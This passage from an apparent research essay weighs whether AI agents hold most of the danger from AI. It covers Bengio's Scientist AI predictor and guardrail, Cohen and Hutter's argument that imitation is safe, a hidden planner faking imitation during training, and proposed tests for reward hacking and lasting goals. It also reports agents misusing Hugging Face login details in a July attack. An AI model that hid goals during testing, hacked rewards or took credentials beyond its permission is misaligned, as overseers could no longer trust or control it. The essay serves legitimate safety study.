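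The finding is therefore stronger evidence for the concern about what agents might do than for the claim that training gives them broad goals. The companies' role also limits what outsiders can conclude. Any company could have silently left the project before approving the use of its private information, and each could remove private details from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

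### Observations that would help to decide

Researchers could test several of the disputed steps without waiting for a superintelligence.

| Test | Result that would support the worry | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an agent influence over later tasks in return for a lower score on this one | It often accepts, without being told to care about later tasks | It refuses, and loses interest when its task ends |
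| Give copies of one pretrained model increasing amounts of RL on long tasks | Its concern for people fades as RL increases | Its concern for people survives, even in unfamiliar situations |
| Let an agent cheaply find out whether its reward depends on the task or the recorded score | It investigates, then takes control of the record | It reports the flaw or carries on with the task |
| Repeat the incoherence study with flawed objectives | Better models fail in more consistent ways | Their failures remain scattered |
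| Let models do research for a long time without new human data | They make progress only as they become more ruthless | They make progress and remain considerate |

The test with later tasks would be especially useful because it distinguishes an agent that only wants to pass the current test from one with a lasting goal. The July agents' sacrifices for each other don't show which kind they were, since many of them expected to fail anyway. Researchers would need agents that could easily pass the current test but would lose something by planning beyond it.

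A reassuring result would be weaker evidence than a worrying one, because a far-sighted AI that recognised the test might behave well to hide its goal. Testing a model throughout its training would reduce this problem, since the model might show a far-sighted goal before it understood enough to hide it.

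## Scientist AI, a proposal to build AI without agency, and the risks that would remain

If agents are the main source of danger from AI, an equally intelligent AI without agency should be much safer. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's neural networks possible, is trying to build one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. We can test Millidge's claim about where most of the danger lies by asking which risks would remain if developers built Scientist AI instead of agents.

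Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, what actions it can take and how strongly it pursues goals. They would keep the intelligence but restrict the actions and the pursuit of goals. They would use such a system to help scientists, check what AI agents propose to do, and research how to build even more capable AI safely.

### How Scientist AI would work

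Scientist AI combines a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference system that uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It is model-based, like the planners Millidge expected, but it doesn't search for actions that earn a reward.

A more detailed design comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It has three stages:

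1. Software labels the training data. If a web page claims that a drug works, the software records that its author wrote this, and not that the drug works. Only such things as direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts.
2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of a statement, given the data. For harder questions, a second model proposes intermediate statements, rather like a chain of thought, and the Predictor estimates how likely each of them is.
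3. Ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the risk of a harm that people have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The labels matter because people often write things that aren't true. Suppose that 10% of drugs of a certain kind work. Researchers publish a paper claiming success for 90% of those that work, but also for 30% of those that don't. After reading one such paper, the Predictor should estimate the chance that the drug works as

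(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

or 25%. A model that only imitated these papers would write that the drug works, because their authors did.

This could be an answer to Millidge's point that a model trained on the internet of 2022 can only repeat what people believed in 2022. But the Predictor might learn to estimate what people would call true instead of what is true. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn what is true because one fact can explain many separate claims, and they accept that experiments must confirm this.

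The other important feature is consequence-invariant training. Suppose the system forecasts that a bank will probably fail. Customers respond by withdrawing their money and the bank fails, so the forecast looks accurate. If developers rewarded forecasts for coming true, they might train a system to make self-fulfilling ones. Developers would instead train Scientist AI on a fixed dataset, and would never reward or select a version based on what happened after it released its predictions. The bank's failure could enter the data for a later version, but only as one more event to explain.

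### The guardrail

Scientist AI could also check the actions of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates what would happen if it did. A check like this might have stopped OpenAI's agents from using Hugging Face's login details in July, if OpenAI had applied it to every action.

The 2026 design measures risk in log-odds, which for a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The code compares two values:

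increase = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds of harm would rise by about 0.69, and a limit of 0.5 would block the answer. But many answers that each pass can still add up to a serious risk. Twenty answers that each add 0.4 would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 75%. The safety argument therefore needs a separate assumption that the total risk stays acceptable.

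A guardrail also has to understand what the agent is doing. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This makes it expensive, because someone has to train a second system on the scale of the best agents.

### The safety case

Even if nobody rewards the Predictor for influencing events, training might produce a dangerous one by accident. It might, for instance, consistently understate the risks of one harmful plan. The 2026 paper limits the chance of this with a short theorem:

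chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If a huge number of networks with random parameters were grouped by how well they happen to do on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

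The proof takes only a few lines, and the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. If a plan had to get past 20 safety checks, and the Predictor had an independent 1% chance of missing the danger in each, the probability of all 20 failing would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But a network's mistakes often have a common cause. If the Predictor has never learned to recognise one kind of hack, it might miss the danger in all 20 checks.

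They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Their argument resembles the counting argument for schemers in reverse, since it starts from how rare dangerous networks are before training. Turner's objection that counting possible networks doesn't show which ones training will produce applies here too. The theorem improves on a simple count because C represents the effect of training, but nobody has measured C for a large model.

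The paper states that it doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It sets requirements for labelling the data but doesn't provide a finished method. The Predictor might also hold beliefs that it can't express in words, and the second model's explanations wouldn't reveal them.

### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, on 3 June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. It published the safety case in July 2026. LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale.

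LawZero's research page lists papers but no finished Scientist AI. In one paper, existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect changes that researchers made to their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to monitoring AI, but it doesn't test whether a powerful Predictor would stay free of goals. Turner objected in 2024 that direct optimisation had not worked at scale, and the same objection therefore applies to Scientist AI.

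LawZero has also moved to shorter-term goals, Bengio said after the Hugging Face attack in a CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. It now wants to show soon that a different kind of training can avoid reward hacking. He compared today's AIs to drivers who are rewarded for arriving quickly and learn to slow down only near speed detectors, and said he would prefer a driver who believes that God is always watching.

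That driver still has a destination, so the comparison describes a well-behaved agent, not an AI without agency. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as part of the organisation's current research. LawZero doesn't regard this as a contradiction, because the agency would come from separate code that people could inspect.

### The case that imitation is safe

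Michael Cohen, who helped design Scientist AI, has also defended AI that simply imitates people. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an undated paper hosted by the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, start from a simple argument:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who did so would then cause or accept human extinction.
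3. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to distinguish from one.
4. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, and an advanced one will probably come close.

They then reply to six arguments from Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and others that an imitator could still be dangerous. In most of these arguments, a planner inside the network takes over its behaviour.

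| How an imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Part of it decides what to think about, and seeks control of the world to make its predictions more accurate | Those decisions have only ever affected its own computation, so the simplest model of their effects includes nothing outside it |
| It accepts a theory that intelligent beings are sending its data and will insert harmful "mistakes" at a crucial moment | The same data have a simpler explanation without these beings |
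| It learns to achieve a goal in the best possible way, because this is simpler than achieving it as a person would | People don't act in the best possible way, and the training data show this |
| It continues a story in which an AI takes over the world | The human author it imitates couldn't write a plan that would work in reality |
| It has to simulate human planning, so it must contain a planner | Working out a plan is different from carrying it out |
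| A hidden planner imitates people during training in order to act freely later | During training the planner would only approve the imitation, so training should replace it with something simpler |

The last reply is the most relevant to schemers. Suppose one part of a network can imitate people, and a hidden planner controls whether it does. During training, the planner always has to allow the imitation. The network would perform just as well if it always imitated people without consulting the planner, and the planner's parameters would be more useful for something else. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

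The first step of their main argument has a gap, because the people who failed to take over the world each had only one body and needed sleep. Bengio and Cohen themselves warn in their 2025 paper that an AI that only imitates human goals could become more capable than any person by running many copies that communicate quickly. A million copies of an ambitious politician might gain power that no politician has had, even if each copy were a faithful imitation.

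The argument also covers only extinction, and an accurate imitation of a skilled fraudster would still commit fraud. It doesn't apply to the best current models either, because developers train them heavily with RL after the imitation stage. If Byrnes is right that imitation can't reach superintelligence, pure imitators may be safe partly because they can't do some important things.

The main argument doesn't apply to Scientist AI, because its designers don't want it to resemble a person. The replies about hidden planners are more relevant, since most of them apply to any system trained to predict.

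Cohen and Hutter say that long-term planning agents pose a much greater extinction risk than imitators, and that regulators should treat the two differently. Their position is close to Millidge's, which isn't surprising, since Cohen also wrote the argument about a planner that takes control of its own reward.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor can build an agent around it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025. The program needs only a short loop:

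1. Choose a goal and list some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Tell the predictor what happened, and repeat.

This is a planner like those described earlier, with the predictor as its world model. Suppose a company wants to double its sales. The predictor gives a 5% chance of success for a new advertisement, 8% for lower prices and 30% for spreading false rumours about a competitor. The loop chooses the rumours, although the predictor has no goals and all its answers were honest. More accurate predictions would make the loop better at finding such plans.

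The guardrail could block the rumours if its designers had included them among the harms. But the guardrail is separate code, so someone who stole the Predictor could run it without the guardrail. The safety case for the Predictor does not rule this out.

Another objection is that a predictor has to represent agents to predict them. To forecast a general's next move, it may have to work out a military plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan isn't an action. This is convincing when the system only outputs a probability, but less so when it writes a program that somebody runs, because the program can carry out the plan. Restricting Scientist AI to probabilities therefore makes it safer, but less convenient than a chatbot that writes code.

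### Why companies prefer agents

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI without agency would lose to agents in the market. One reason is that agents don't have to wait for people. If a task takes 1,000 actions and a person needs a minute to approve each one, approval alone takes almost 17 hours. The other reason is that agents can learn better, because they can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and which tools to use.

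The Scientist AI proposal partly addresses both points. An automatic guardrail can check actions much faster than a person can, and Bengio and colleagues think a system can design good experiments without RL, by predicting how much each one would reveal. But someone still has to run the experiments, and a company that lets its AI run them will usually get results sooner.

TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that OpenAI and Google are investing heavily in agents, and that Bengio thinks we don't need agents to get the benefits of AI. He may be right about many of the benefits, such as new medicines, but companies also want AI that can do an employee's job. The 2025 paper cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and acknowledges that competition favours systems with more autonomy. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos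 de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that most leading companies are still pursuing agents because they are under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs.

Scientist AI therefore seems more realistic as a guardrail on agents than as a complete replacement for them. Companies could keep selling agents and pay for the extra check, especially if a law or an insurer required it. But most of the agents' risk would remain whenever the guardrail failed or a company chose not to use it.

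### Risks that need no agency in the AI

Of the four worries Turner listed in 2024, only the first, that people would give agents large projects, clearly depends on AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and treats loss of control as one kind of malfunction. Neither list gives the size of each risk, but both include several that Scientist AI would not remove.

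Biological misuse is the clearest example. Someone who wants to make a weapon could ask an honest, accurate predictor which of several designs is most likely to work, and the answer would be very useful to them. The guardrail should refuse such questions, but it would have to recognise dangerous research that looks like ordinary medical research. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skills, which a prediction can't supply.

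In cybersecurity, an attacker could use a predictor to estimate which parts of a program contain an exploitable flaw. Defenders could ask the same question and repair the flaw first. Removing agency would make a difference, because attackers would have to carry out the attack themselves or write software to do it, instead of launching hundreds of agents as OpenAI did in its test.

Scientist AI might worsen the concentration of power. A government that could accurately predict protests, or a company that could predict markets better than anyone else, would have a large advantage. An honest predictor also wouldn't betray a dictator, whereas an AI with its own goals might. Bengio told CBS News that even if researchers solve alignment, people could still use very powerful AI against each other, and he thinks democracies will need much stronger institutions.

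In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, they could gradually lose their influence without any AI trying to take it. Alignment alone wouldn't prevent this, because an agent that always obeyed its owner could still replace workers. Leaving out agency might help more, because people would still have to act on a predictor's advice. But the predictor could replace much of their judgement, for example in deciding who gets a loan.

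| Risk | Does the AI need goals of its own? | Likely effect of using Scientist AI instead of agents |
|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes human control | Yes | Large reduction, if the design works and nobody turns it into an agent |
| Biological misuse | No | Small reduction, or an increase if its predictions are better |
| Cyberattacks | No | Fewer automatic attacks, but similar help with finding flaws |
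| Concentration of power | No | Less automation, but more reliable help for those in control |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Probably slower |

The loop around a predictor is hard to place in this table. If a criminal builds one and it does far more damage than they intended, we could call the result either misuse or loss of control. The share of risk we assign to agents depends partly on which label we choose.

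### Three ways to measure "most of the danger"

Whether agents account for most of the danger depends on what we count. Bengio and colleagues distinguish how likely a harmful event is from how bad it would be, and say that the likelihood of losing control is very hard to determine. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Source | Chance of a catastrophe | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
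|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes control | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| People misuse AI | 10% | 100 million | 10 million |

With these numbers, misuse is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but agents account for about 89% of the expected deaths and all of the extinction risk. If the chance of an agent escaping control were 0.1% instead of 1%, its expected deaths would fall to 8 million, and misuse would be the larger danger by that measure. Agents would still account for all of the extinction risk, unless misuse could also produce an engineered disease capable of killing everyone.

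Counting deaths also leaves out some of the worst possibilities. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for centuries might kill relatively few people yet do enormous harm. If we give that outcome a lot of weight, concentration of power accounts for a much larger share of the total risk.

Agents have probably caused a small part of the harm from AI so far. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and chatbots have encouraged dangerous beliefs in vulnerable people. Bengio and colleagues count the chatbots' behaviour as misalignment because training rewarded them for pleasing users, although it involved no long-term plan. But past harm is a poor guide to the risk from systems that can do things earlier ones couldn't, as the July attack showed.

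Expert surveys don't settle which source of AI risk is the largest. The 2025 paper cites surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence, including extinction, above 10%, but these estimates don't separate agents from misuse and other causes. In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers about separate causes. The 75 people who replied disagreed considerably about which kinds of catastrophe were most likely, and most were very uncertain about their own estimates.

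Even if most of the danger does come from agents, that would not confirm Millidge's claim, which was only about systems that optimise reward directly. Scientist AI would also replace agents like those in the July attack, which learned their behaviour through RL and had no separate planner searching for their actions. Direct optimisers therefore account for at most as much risk as Scientist AI would remove.
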